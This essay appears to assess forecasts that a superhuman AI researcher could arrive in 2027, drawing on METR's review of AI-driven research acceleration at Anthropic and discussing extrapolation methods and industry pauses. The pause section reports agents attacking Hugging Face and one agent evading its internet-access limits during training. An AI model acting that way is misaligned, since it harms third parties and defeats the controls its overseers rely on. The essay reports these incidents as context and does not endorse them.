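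The reason McCandlish gives is plausible, but the case also shows why outside checks matter. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that it had passed that level. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

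METR's independence had limits too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens from the company, and that one team member had received and declined a job offer there. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed that person's work. METR itself disclosed these facts and said it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

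### From a faster pace to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues translated METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. This is about what we get if the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). With the same 80% share, METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives about 1.2 to 2.6.

In the scenario, AI speeds up progress by this much about five months later, in spring 2027. Actual progress had thus gone from behind the scenario to ahead of it in one year, although the early 2026 grading covered many of the scenario's predictions and the November one covers only how much AI speeds up research.

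The authors then tried several ways of extending the new data to an SAR.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
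| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software-only feedback loop | 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

"Research taste" is skill at choosing experiments and judging which ideas are promising. The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about its inputs. The dates for uplift per ECI point depend on how much AI was already helping a year earlier. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

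February 2027 is the least convincing date in the table. The group's model can usually match a 1.7-fold speed-up only if AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. METR's tests that November are evidence against this, since its researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is only one kind of research, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be better at it. But when the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the dates became later.

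The agreement between the methods is weaker than it looks, because most of them use data from Anthropic and several rely on the same acceleration in different forms. If that acceleration is temporary, most of the 2027 dates will be too early.

A date also depends on how much progress AI still has to make. There are just under 14 months between 10 November 2026 and the end of 2027. At 1.9 times the old pace, AI would make about as much progress in that time as it used to make in 26 months. If an SAR was further away than that, research would have to keep speeding up to produce one in 2027. METR's index measures the pace of progress but doesn't set a threshold for an SAR.

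### How much one report should change a forecast

In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The group treated the result mainly as evidence that its model was wrong. Its preliminary search for the mistake was inconclusive.

The result seemed so unlikely beforehand that there is also reason to question the measurement. To illustrate the effect of the starting belief with invented percentages, suppose METR would report a speed-up of this size 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who initially gave the speed-up a 4% chance of being real should raise that to 25% after the report, while someone who started at 30% should raise it to 77%.

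Zvi Mowshowitz would start much higher than 4%. He points out that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Opus 5.5. Yet in *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people now expected superintelligence that year. He notes that small changes in the estimated acceleration can change the date dramatically. Unless there is a slowdown, he would still be surprised if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028.

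The evidence for the acceleration has several weaknesses:

- It comes from one company. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4.
- The index covers tasks with checkable answers. METR is unsure how far the gains extend to broader, less well-defined work.
- The fast period is about a year long and contains few models, and the best scores are approaching the top of Anthropic's benchmarks.
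- Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its earlier pace was really a third higher, 1.9 falls to about 1.4.

The last point could explain the difference between Anthropic and the rest of the industry. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The public data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and a forecaster who uses 1.4 will get later dates from the same methods.

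METR also lists reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had recently risen again, more automation could speed up research further, and the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within a year. But it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in that view.

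The case for some acceleration at Anthropic is fairly good, since the benchmark data, the interviews and the company's private estimates all support it. For an SAR to arrive in 2027, that acceleration would also have to last or grow, and AI would have to acquire the judgement it still lacks in METR's public tests.

### What a deliberate slowdown would do

Even if the extrapolation is sound, companies or governments could make the forecast wrong by slowing AI development. Lifland and colleagues hope they will, because they think companies aren't on course to make a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) safe. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

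Some developers had already held back parts of their work in 2026. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, it announced a broader pause covering tool use by its most capable models, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it.

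Short pauses make little difference to a yearly trend, since losing two weeks reduces a year's progress by only about 4%. The table shows the effect of larger changes, assuming an SAR needs another 26 months of progress at the old pace, which is how much a steady 1.9-fold pace would produce by the end of 2027.

| From 10 November 2026 | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times the old pace | End of 2027 |
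| Six-month pause, then 1.9 times the old pace | Mid-2028 |
| The old pace | Early 2029 |
| Half the old pace | Early 2031 |

A pause could have a larger effect if it also interrupted recursive self-improvement. When a company stops its best models from using tools, its researchers lose the models' help as well as the next round of training. But work on algorithms can continue during a pause in training, and a company that saves its ideas may catch up quickly afterwards. A pause at one company also does not stop its competitors.

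By November there was little sign that the calls for pacing had slowed Anthropic. One unreleased model in METR's data finished training in August or September, and the next in September or October, around or after the date of Amodei's essay. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which gave it a commercial reason to keep improving its models.

Unlike von Foerster's equation, the November forecast at least allows for people changing course, but this makes it harder to grade. If governments or companies slow development substantially and no SAR appears in 2027, nobody will be able to tell from that whether the extrapolation was correct.
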